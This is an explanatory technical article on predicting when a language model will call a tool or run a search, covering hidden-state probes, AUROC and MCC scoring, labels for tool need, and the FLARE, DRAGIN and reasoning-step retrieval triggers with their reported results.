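# Hidden-State Predictors of When a Language Model Will Call a Tool or Search

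## What can be predicted about a tool call from a model's internal state?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. Developers now routinely connect these models to tools such as search engines, calculators, databases and code interpreters. The model uses a tool by writing a short structured message called a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

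Whether a model calls a tool usually depends on its own output for each request, not on a fixed rule. An unnecessary search adds expense and delay and may bring in misleading material, while skipping a needed search leaves the model to answer from its parameters alone. Researchers have therefore tried to predict whether a model will call a tool, or needs to, from quantities inside the model before it acts. These include the spread of its next-token probabilities, its attention weights, and the output of small classifiers applied to its hidden states.

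### One request, step by step

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark that includes the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the coolant class for Taskforce Nimbus-73?" They made up the taskforce and its coolant, so no model can have seen the second answer in training. A model with a search tool might be given both questions.

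Both questions reach the model inside a longer prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the term "harness" for the code that builds this prompt, processes the model's output and runs the external tools. Before the question, the harness places role instructions, a description of each available tool and its arguments (the tool schema), and a template showing the format of a call. This added text is much longer than the question. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* by Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used prompts of several hundred tokens, as well as customer-service dialogues in which 16 to 43 tools and the earlier turns took up between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens.

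The model then makes a forward pass over the prompt. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this running total the residual stream, the other common name for it.

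Within a layer, information passes from one token to another only through attention. An attention head computes, for token i, a weight on token i itself and on each token before it:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the head derives from the two hidden states, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The head mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If a head at the end of the prompt puts a weight of 0.4 on "Nimbus", 40% of the mixture comes from that token. The token's share of the influence may differ, because the vector the head copies from it may be large or small and later layers may not use it.

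Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token is the first whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. This token is often formatting that marks the start of the model's reply rather than part of the question. The model normalises the token's hidden state after the last layer and multiplies it by the output weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Most probes in this field use the hidden state at this token, which adds almost no computation because the model has to run the forward pass anyway.

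Now the model writes its first output token. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, a special marker opens every tool call, and any other first token begins a direct answer. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, as Gong and colleagues point out, the whole question of calling or not calling comes down to whether that marker ranks first. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, turn the same observation into a number:

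P(call) = p(marker) / (p(marker) + p(best other token))

If the marker has a probability of 0.60 and the best alternative has 0.20, P(call) is 0.75. If the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), it calls whenever P(call) is above 0.5. Reasoning models complicate this because they write a reasoning trace, perhaps hundreds of tokens long, before the call or the answer.

In the Nimbus-73 example, the model should ideally output the marker. It then writes the name of the search tool and a query, the harness runs the search and inserts the results, and the model answers from them. Answering with the help of retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The simplest form searches on every question. Adaptive retrieval searches only when some signal indicates that the model needs it, and the oldest candidate for that signal is entropy.

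Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. For next-token probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and with this logarithm the unit is the bit. If the model puts 0.97 on "Paris" and the remaining 0.03 on one other token, H is about 0.19 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, H is about 3.3 bits. It is tempting to treat the second case as ignorance, and often it will be, but entropy concerns tokens and not facts. A model may hesitate between "Paris" and "The" as the opening word of a perfectly correct reply, and it may put 0.97 on the wrong year.

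### Training a probe and scoring it

Entropy compresses the model's state into one figure that somebody chose in advance. A probe leaves the choice of figure to data. The usual version is a linear probe, which takes a hidden state h and returns

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and p rises as h moves in that direction.

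To train the probe, researchers run the language model on a set of questions, store the hidden states and give each question a label y, for instance 1 if it needs a tool and 0 if it doesn't. They then adjust w and b so as to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The language model itself stays frozen. Many groups add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), among them *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), where the label is whether a finished tool call is correct.

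The penalty matters because hidden states are so large. Sun and colleagues join the hidden states from all layers into one input and train on 900 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe has more than 130,000 weights to fit to 900 labels. A probe that large could fit the training questions perfectly even if the labels were random, so it has to be tested on questions that weren't used in training. Sun and colleagues test on 2,250 other questions, and Cheng and colleagues hold back 30% of their data. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

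One weakness survives a clean split. A group that tries a probe at every layer and every token position, and then picks out the best test score, will get a figure that is a little too good, since luck helped to choose it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, avoid this by fixing the last layer in advance, and they note that their results are for that reason a lower bound on what a search over layers might find. (Their probe is also not linear but a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron.)

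One of the two scores that recur in this literature is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen question from the positive class gets a higher p than a randomly chosen question from the negative class. If 40 of 100 questions need a tool, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one question that needs a tool and one that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the probe puts 2,160 of those pairs in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no cut-off between "call" and "don't call", but an agent does need a cut-off, and a good AUROC doesn't show where to put it.

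The Matthews correlation coefficient, MCC, scores the probe after somebody has fixed the cut-off. Suppose that on the same 100 questions the probe does this:

| | Tool needed | Tool not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts "needed" | 30 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
| Probe predicts "not needed" | 10 (false negatives) | 55 (true negatives) |

The formula multiplies the two kinds of success, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

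MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

= (30 × 55 − 5 × 10) / √(35 × 40 × 60 × 65) = 1,600 / 2,337 ≈ 0.68

The probe's accuracy here is 85%, which overstates its skill because always predicting "not needed" would be 60% accurate. This problem gets worse as fewer questions need a tool. If only 5 questions in 100 needed one, always predicting "not needed" would be 95% accurate, but its MCC would be 0 by convention (the formula gives zero over zero). Cheng and colleagues use MCC for this reason and offer a rule of thumb in which 0.3 to 0.5 is moderate to good and anything above 0.5 is good to strong. By that standard, the probe's MCC of 0.68 is strong, though the probe still misses a quarter of the questions that need a tool.

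### Need, utility and decision

None of these scores means much until one knows what the labels were. "Predicting tool use" covers at least three different targets.

Tool need is whether the model would fail, or fail too often, if it had to answer the question alone. Tool utility is whether using the tool would improve the answer, so it also depends on the tool. The tool-call decision is whether the model actually emits a call.

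Wu, Lee and colleagues separate the three by running each question under three conditions. In the first the model has no tool, in the second it must use the tool, and in the third the choice is left to the model. If s_NT and s_AT are the quality scores without and with the tool, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a question counts as needing the tool when s_NT falls below an acceptable level, and the utility of the tool is the difference

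Δ = s_AT − s_NT

Δ can therefore never exceed 1 − s_NT, since a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain. Need sets an upper limit on utility but no lower limit. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described 500 entities from real chat logs. Its unaided answers scored low or middling on factual accuracy for 350 of them, and web search raised the answer to a higher score band in only 44% of those cases. For the other 150, where the unaided answer was already good, search lowered the band for 32%. The calculator results were starker. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, often failed to use the calculator properly even on sums it could not do unaided, so need was high but the benefit was frequently absent.

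This makes utility difficult to predict with a probe, because a hidden state computed before the search cannot contain the results. At best, it can encode an estimate of how similar searches turn out.

Need and decision come apart in a more ordinary way. Cross them and there are four cells:

| | Model calls the search tool | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | Looks up Nimbus-73 | Invents a coolant class |
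| Tool not needed | Looks up the capital of France | Writes "Paris" |

A designer wants questions to fall in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells are mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues found that together they held roughly a quarter to a half of all questions, depending on the model and the dataset.

A probe's score depends on whether it is measured against the model's decision to call a tool or against the need for one. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 questions need a tool. If the model calls a tool on 50 of the 100, 25 that need it and 25 that don't, a probe that predicts every decision correctly has an MCC of 1 against the decision. Scored against need, the same predictions contain 25 true positives, 25 false positives, 15 false negatives and 35 true negatives, and the MCC drops to about 0.20. An engineer who used this probe to reduce unnecessary searches would only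 reproduce the model's existing decisions, including the mistaken ones.

High scores for decision probes are less impressive at some positions than they seem. If a model's first token determines whether it calls a tool or answers, the output weights already compute the call marker's score from the final hidden state by a linear operation, after normalisation. The decision must therefore be present in the last layer for a linear probe to find. Success is more informative in earlier layers, or before a reasoning trace begins, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that the decision can be read there. Nor does it guarantee that need can be read at any layer, since no output token represents need.

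### Where the labels for need come from

Researchers can see from a model's output whether it decided to call a tool, but they have to construct a label for whether it needed one. Some earlier work asked human annotators, or a strong language model acting as judge, whether a question called for a tool. This works for today's weather, which no model can know, and for paraphrasing a paragraph, which takes no outside information. It fails for tasks between these extremes, because one model may easily multiply two three-digit numbers while another can't.

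Sun and colleagues instead make the model answer without the tool and label the question as needing one if the answer is wrong. This takes little effort and makes the label specific to the model being tested, but lucky guesses can produce wrong labels. Some of their questions ask whether a number is prime, and a model that guesses will be right about half the time and so appear not to need help.

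Cheng and colleagues run each question 10 times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7 (which sets how randomly the model picks tokens), and count the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers are correct. A model that guessed randomly each time on a yes-or-no question would pass about once in a thousand tries, but one that made the same lucky guess every time would still pass.

Under the strict rule, the share of questions labeled as needing a tool depends on the number of runs, N. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, independently on each run, the question is labeled as needing a tool with probability 0.10 after one run, about 0.65 after ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 0.79 after fifteen. Cheng and colleagues found that, averaged over four models, the share rose from 26.2% at N = 5 to 32.0% at N = 10 and 34.7% at N = 15 on arithmetic problems, and from 22.5% to 28.2% to 31.4%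 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 0.9 mattered less. No single N is correct, because whether a question needs a tool depends on how much error is acceptable. Someone who can tolerate one wrong answer in ten should use a looser rule than someone who can't.

Differences between models are larger still. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems with N = 10, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for about 14% and Llama 3.2 3B for about 52%. One model's labels would therefore be the wrong ones for training a probe on the other. A benchmark's intended difficulty can't replace these labels either. Without tools, the six models tested by Sun and colleagues solved on average only 69.4% of the tasks labelled easy and 15.5% of those labelled hard.

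### Information present and information used

If a probe predicts well whether a model needs a tool, on new questions and with labels made for that model, then the hidden state contains information about that need, at least for questions like those tested. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it calls a tool or fails to.

A hidden state contains much information that has no bearing on a particular output. For example, a probe could easily be trained to tell whether a request is in French or English, but its success wouldn't show that the language of the request causes the search. Similarly, models fail at sums with many digits, so a probe that detects "many digits" will predict need on arithmetic rather well, whether or not the network contains an estimate of the model's own ability.

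Wu, Wang and colleagues studied the related question of which tool a request needs. They gave the request alone to a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors and has no access to the language model's hidden states. It identified the tool about as well as the hidden states did. They concluded that the hidden state contains information about which tool is needed, but perhaps only because it contains the request's topic. I think a probe that predicts whether a tool is needed should at least be compared with a predictor that uses only the question's text, even if the probe's AUROC is high.

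To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs and see whether the call changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as distinguishing a causal signal from a merely predictive one, and they and others have run such tests on the decision to call a tool. Need cannot be tested in the same way because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, the output shows whether the model called a tool but not its internal assessment of whether it needed one. Researchers therefore cannot check whether an intervention changed that assessment. Cheng and colleagues accept that their own result for need remains correlational.

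The idea that a model's state might reveal what it can answer is older than tool-calling agents. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In 2023 and 2024, adaptive retrieval methods such as FLARE, from Jiang and colleagues, and DRAGIN, from Su and colleagues, used signals of uncertainty that arise while the model writes to trigger a search. Probes aimed at tool calls followed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several, including MeCo, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that uses hidden representations to decide whether to trigger a tool, and 2026 work by Healy and colleagues on signs of hallucination in the choice of tool. MeCo still treated the need for a tool as a fixed property of the question, and work in 2026 introduced labels that depend on each model's own failures.

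## How do token probabilities and attention trigger a search?

The oldest triggers for adaptive retrieval rely on token probabilities rather than a tool call from the model. The harness checks the probabilities of the tokens the model produces, and when they indicate too much uncertainty, it interrupts the answer and runs a search. FLARE and DRAGIN, the two best-known methods of this kind, need no training. They differ in which tokens they count and how they build the query.

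### FLARE

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed FLARE for answers that run over several sentences. It starts with an ordinary search on the user's question and then works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents in its prompt.
2. The harness compares the probability of each token in the draft with a threshold θ. If none falls below θ, the draft stands.
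3. If any token falls below θ, the harness turns the draft into a query and searches.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the new documents in its prompt.

The raw draft makes a poor query because it may contain errors. In the paper's example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware, and searching for that sentence might return misleading pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore deletes the improbable tokens from the query or asks a second model to write a question about them ("Which university did Joe Biden attend?"). On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each require linking two facts from Wikipedia, deleting the tokens raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 48.8% to 51.0%.

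The harness never searches when θ is 0 and searches on every sentence when θ is 1. One token with a probability below θ is enough to trigger a search, so long sentences trigger searches more often than short ones. If each token had an independent 5% chance of falling below θ, a 10-token sentence would trigger a search 40% of the time and a 20-token sentence 64% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, with up to 500 questions from each of four datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 28.2% without retrieval and 39.4% with one search on the question. FLARE reached 51.0%, compared with 47.8% for the best competing method, which used hand-written examples to make the model break the question into parts. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9%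 to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE gained around a point on long answers and on summaries, and showed no significant gain on two further datasets.

They also tried a version in which the model requested searches by writing "[Search(query)]" in the middle of its answer, which is effectively a tool call. This version reached only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The model tended to request too few searches, so the researchers added 2.0 to the logit of the opening bracket, which multiplies its odds by about seven. Worse queries may explain part of the gap, but the result is an early sign that a model's uncertainty can be a better guide to when to search than its own requests.

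### DRAGIN

FLARE gives every token the same standing, whether it is a date or the word "home". Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, weighted the uncertainty of each token by how much the rest of the text draws on it. Their score for token i is

S(i) = H(i) × a_max(i) × s(i)

H(i) is the entropy, in nats, of the distribution from which the model picked token i. The factor a_max(i) is the largest attention weight from any later token to token i in the model's last layer. The factor s(i) is 0 if the token is a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and 1 otherwise. The harness searches when S(i) exceeds a threshold θ for any token.

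Suppose the model has three candidates for the next token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is

H = 0.5 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 × ln 4 ≈ 1.04 nats

If a token's entropy is 1.04 nats and the strongest attention it receives from a later token is 0.4, its score is 1.04 × 0.4 ≈ 0.42. If the probabilities are instead 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13 nats, and the same attention gives a score of 0.05. The first token scores higher, but it would not have triggered a search in the main experiments, where the threshold θ was between 0.6 and 1.5. With an attention of 0.4, a score of 0.6 requires an entropy of 1.5 nats, roughly that of a choice between four or five equally probable tokens.

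Since a_max(i) depends on later tokens, the model has to write past a token before the harness can score it. If the score is too high, the harness cuts the text off just before that token and searches. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises DRAGIN as reactive because it can search only after the uncertainty has appeared in the text.

Attention also determines the search query. From all the text before the uncertain token, including the question, the harness selects the 25 or 35 tokens with the highest attention weights from that token. It uses them, in their original order, as the query.

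Su and colleagues compare DRAGIN with FLARE on a question about the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played. The model correctly named the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but wrongly gave its capacity as 4,250. DRAGIN triggered a search at that number, with the query "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", and retrieved a page from which the model took the correct figure, 3,677. FLARE triggered a search one sentence earlier, because the model had assigned "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" probabilities below FLARE's threshold. FLARE then deleted those words from its query, including most of the arena's name, and the search returned nothing useful.

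The experiments covered three open-weight models, Vicuna-13B and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, on four datasets. With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN reached 30.4% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 27.0% for searching at every sentence and 22.4% for FLARE. On HotpotQA, another set of chained questions, the same model scored 31.4% with DRAGIN, 26.7% with a search at every sentence and 18.0% with FLARE, which was worse than no retrieval (22.3%). DRAGIN was best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the abstract claims superior results on all tasks. Llama 2 7B did better on StrategyQA with no retrieval, and Llama 2 13B did better on IIRC, a reading-comprehension set, with a single search.

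### What later comparisons found

Both papers compared their methods with their own reimplementations of competing methods. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) ran a more even test in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, comparing 35 methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. Twenty-seven of the methods were plain uncertainty scores. One of these, "maximum entropy", is the highest token entropy in an answer the model gives without searching. A small classifier uses this score to decide whether to search once and answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

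| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 44.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 31.8 (0) | 28.6 (0) |
| One search on every question | 49.6 (1) | 61.0 (1) | 37.4 (1) | 41.0 (1) |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 (0.73) | 65.0 (0.22) | 37.6 (0.95) | 41.4 (0.99) |
| FLARE | 45.0 (2.07) | 64.8 (1.39) | 42.4 (2.85) | 37.2 (4.07) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (2.24) | 66.6 (2.06) | 45.6 (2.92) | 43.0 (2.56) |

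On the simple factual questions in the first two datasets, the plain entropy score did about as well as the elaborate methods with far fewer searches. On TriviaQA, it searched on about one question in five and beat always searching. On the two sets of chained questions, it searched on nearly every question, so it was hardly adaptive, and its accuracy matched that of searching once per question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the accuracy on chained questions comparable, which is fair for HotpotQA but not for 2WikiMultihopQA, where DRAGIN scored eight points higher.

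DRAGIN's lead there seems to come more from searching repeatedly than from searching at the right moments. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence of the model's reasoning, scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 43.8% on HotpotQA, about the same as DRAGIN. DRAGIN's trigger reached that level with about a third fewer searches on the first dataset and a quarter fewer on the second. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested directly whether each method's score separated the questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't, and DRAGIN did poorly. However, Su and colleagues had found that DRAGIN's timing worked best on both models they tried when they held the query fixed on IIRC and varied only the timing.

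### Where the signals break

Neither method triggers a search when the model is confident but wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an entropy-based controller that skipped retrieval in this situation. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, but the two groups overlapped, and the overlap included popular misconceptions such as misattributed quotations.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how common confident errors are on questions a model can answer correctly. They took trivia questions that the model answered correctly every time when asked directly, and added a harmless preamble, such as a schoolchild's request for help with a project. The model then got some of them wrong. The researchers scored its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first answer token, and chose the cut-off that best separated wrong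 answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. These figures don't apply to questions the model can't answer, which most need a search.

The opposite error is a needless search, which happens when token probabilities are low only because a correct answer could be worded in several ways. FLARE's search about the hockey arena looks like an example, since the sentence was correct and one of the low-probability tokens was "home". Simhi and colleagues likewise found many correct answers with low certainty. DRAGIN's stop-word filter removes some of this noise. Semantic entropy (Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) is a more thorough solution. It groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups, but it requires generating the answer several times. In *SEAKR*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave the same problem as a reason to compare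 the model's hidden states across sampled answers rather than their wording.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets and models. FLARE used a θ of 0.8 on three of its datasets and 0.4 on StrategyQA. DRAGIN's thresholds for Llama 2 13B ranged from 0.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA to 1.25 on IIRC, and its thresholds on StrategyQA were 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5 for the three models. Su and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as insensitive to the setting. When they varied θ between 0.3 and 1.0 with Llama 2 13B, exact match stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%. (They label this test as HotpotQA, but its result at 0.6 is identical to their main 2WikiMultihopQA result, so it probably used that dataset.) Accuracy may thus be fairly stable while the number of searches, which an operator pays for, is not. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) adds that a threshold tuned on an even mix of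 answerable and unanswerable questions will not transfer directly to a service with a different mix, and recommends recalibrating for each domain.

The last difficulty is post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jiang and colleagues justified FLARE by observing that large models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that tokens with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Simhi and colleagues compared raw models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the tuned ones less well calibrated. About 20% of the raw Mistral 7B's wrong answers had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's wrong answers had a certainty of 0.9 or more. A higher threshold can make up for some of this if tuning raises all probabilities together and keeps their order, but it can't help where a wrong answer has become more certain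 than a right one.

Post-training also teaches models to reply "I don't know", and they may do so with high probability on every token. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports that such refusals have the same low entropy as confident correct answers. An entropy trigger would then skip the search even though the model has replied that it lacks the answer. A harness could catch these cases by checking the text for a refusal. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from uncertainty signals in the output.

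### Reasoning models

Reasoning models strain these triggers further. Their traces can run to 12,000 tokens or more, so a rule that fires on any doubtful token has thousands of chances to misfire, and some of the models, such as OpenAI's o1, don't expose token probabilities or attention at all. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, moved the decision from the token to the reasoning step, a stretch of text that completes one inference. A small classifier, which they trained on 2,847 traces with hand-marked boundaries, cuts the trace into steps of 127 tokens on average. Each step r then gets an uncertainty score:

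U(r) = 0.40 × U_verb + 0.35 × U_ent + 0.25 × U_cons

For U_verb, the model rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its current conclusion is correct. The paper mentions only dividing this rating by 100, which would make high confidence count as high uncertainty. Its worked example implies that the result is also subtracted from 1, since U_verb is 0.31 for the well-known fact that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. U_ent measures the document collection rather than the model, scoring how ambiguous or thin the collection is on the people, places and things named in the step. For U_cons, the model writes three alternative continuations at important steps, and disagreement between them raises the score.

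In the same worked case, the first search came at a step with a U_verb of 0.68 and a U_ent of 0.81, which together contribute 0.56 to the score. The score is one input to a policy, a small neural network that also receives the question, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches, and outputs a probability of searching. If that probability is above 0.65, the harness pauses the model at the end of the step, adds the retrieved passages and lets it continue.

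Guo and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = F1 − λ₁ × (number of searches) − λ₂ × (search time)

F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. If F1 runs from 0 to 1, then at the final λ₁ of 0.1 an extra search must raise F1 by at least 0.1 to offset its penalty. Training started with λ₁ at 0.5 so that the policy first learned to search only where the benefit was large. The reasoning model stayed frozen.

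The main tests used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain two to four facts, the results were:

| Method | F1 (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Search-R1 (trained to issue its own searches) | 66.8 | 2.4 |
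| Step score and learned policy | 71.2 | 1.8 |

The lead over Search-R1 was smaller on HotpotQA (2.6 points) and 2WikiMultihopQA (2.3 points). A policy trained on HotpotQA still reached 68.9% on MuSiQue.

Timing accounts for much of the result. When Guo and colleagues replaced the score with random triggers but kept the average number of searches at 1.8, F1 fell to 62.7%, about the same as FLARE. Removing the stated confidence lowered F1 by 2.8 points, removing the entity measure by 2.1, and removing the consistency check by 0.9. Replacing the learned threshold with a fixed one lowered F1 by 2.3 points and raised the average number of searches to 2.4, so most of the advantage over random timing remained without a learned threshold.

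Of the 847 failures examined, 43% happened because the needed document was missing from the collection, which better search timing can't fix. Another 31% came from searches that interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches, and the rest came from bad queries. On 12% of questions, mostly simple ones, a single search at the start would have done better.

None of the three components needs access to the model's internals, so the method can run on o1. However, Guo and colleagues could not ask o1 for a confidence rating during its reasoning, so they estimated it from the text of the reasoning steps. The estimate predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.83 for open-weight models' own ratings, and F1 on MuSiQue was 68.9%.

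## Do hidden states show whether a model needs to look something up?

A search trigger based on token probabilities can only work after the model starts writing, and it misses answers that are wrong but confident. The hidden state at the end of the question is available before the answer begins. If it separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, a division called the model's knowledge boundary, a harness could use it to decide whether to search before the model writes anything.

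Work on predicting that boundary goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They first had models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that the answer was correct. They then trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly. A search trigger needs something like P(IK), because P(IK) can be predicted from the question alone, without a proposed answer.

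The trained models predicted P(IK) well and partly generalised to new tasks, but their estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated, so a harness might need a different cut-off for each kind of question. Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint for solving a maths problem, so it depends on the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training. This helps a system that searches repeatedly, because the estimate should rise once the system retrieves a useful document.

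### Probing the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a very simple probe on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question they stored the hidden state at the last prompt token, let the model answer at temperature 0, and marked the answer right or wrong. They averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference as a direction:

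w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

A positive score puts the question on the "correct" side. Because the method estimates only two averages, it can find a signal only if the signal lies along a fairly simple direction. The experiment involved no tools, but the labels record whether the model fails without help, based on one run per question, so this is a probe for tool need.

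The researchers chose the best layer for each model using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which they left out of all later tests. AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The researchers then computed the direction on the other TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five further datasets. Three asked for the birth years of notable people, the countries in which cities lie, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The other two were simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths word problems.

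They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The other was to train a logistic regression on embeddings of the questions, made by a separate OpenAI model, to predict whether the language model would be right. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
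|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. The evidence in favor of hidden states therefore comes from other kinds of questions. The direction learned from trivia was the best of the three methods for all six models on birth years and cities, and for five of six on sums and medals. The exception on sums was Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence reached 0.91. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text-only predictor learned cues specific to trivia questions, while the hidden states contain information about the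 model's own competence that also applies to other questions.

Finding the direction also took little data. It worked well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples.

Directions learned from narrower, smaller datasets gave less consistent results. Most worked on questions from their own dataset, but some failed on others. Most were also close to orthogonal, so a question's position along one gives almost no information about its position along another. Only the directions for cities and birth years resembled each other and the one from TriviaQA. The researchers suspect that some of these probes had found features of a dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers. A developer who trains a probe on questions from one narrow service could easily have the same problem, and a good score on held-out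 questions from that service wouldn't reveal it.

No method predicted success on GSM8K. Arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the direction from trivia worked very well on simple sums. That result also counts against Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate representations. The number of steps is a more likely obstacle. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, and whether a chain of calculations comes out right may depend on steps the model hasn't yet computed when it finishes reading the question.

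Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had lower scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong, even though the training labels treated both as incorrect. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction thus behaves much like a measure of confidence, or perhaps of how famous the subject is.

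### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A correlation with "I don't know" leaves open what happens inside the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The directions d_j are the same for all inputs, while the activations a_j vary, and most of them are zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature or latent, and hope that it corresponds to something a person can name.

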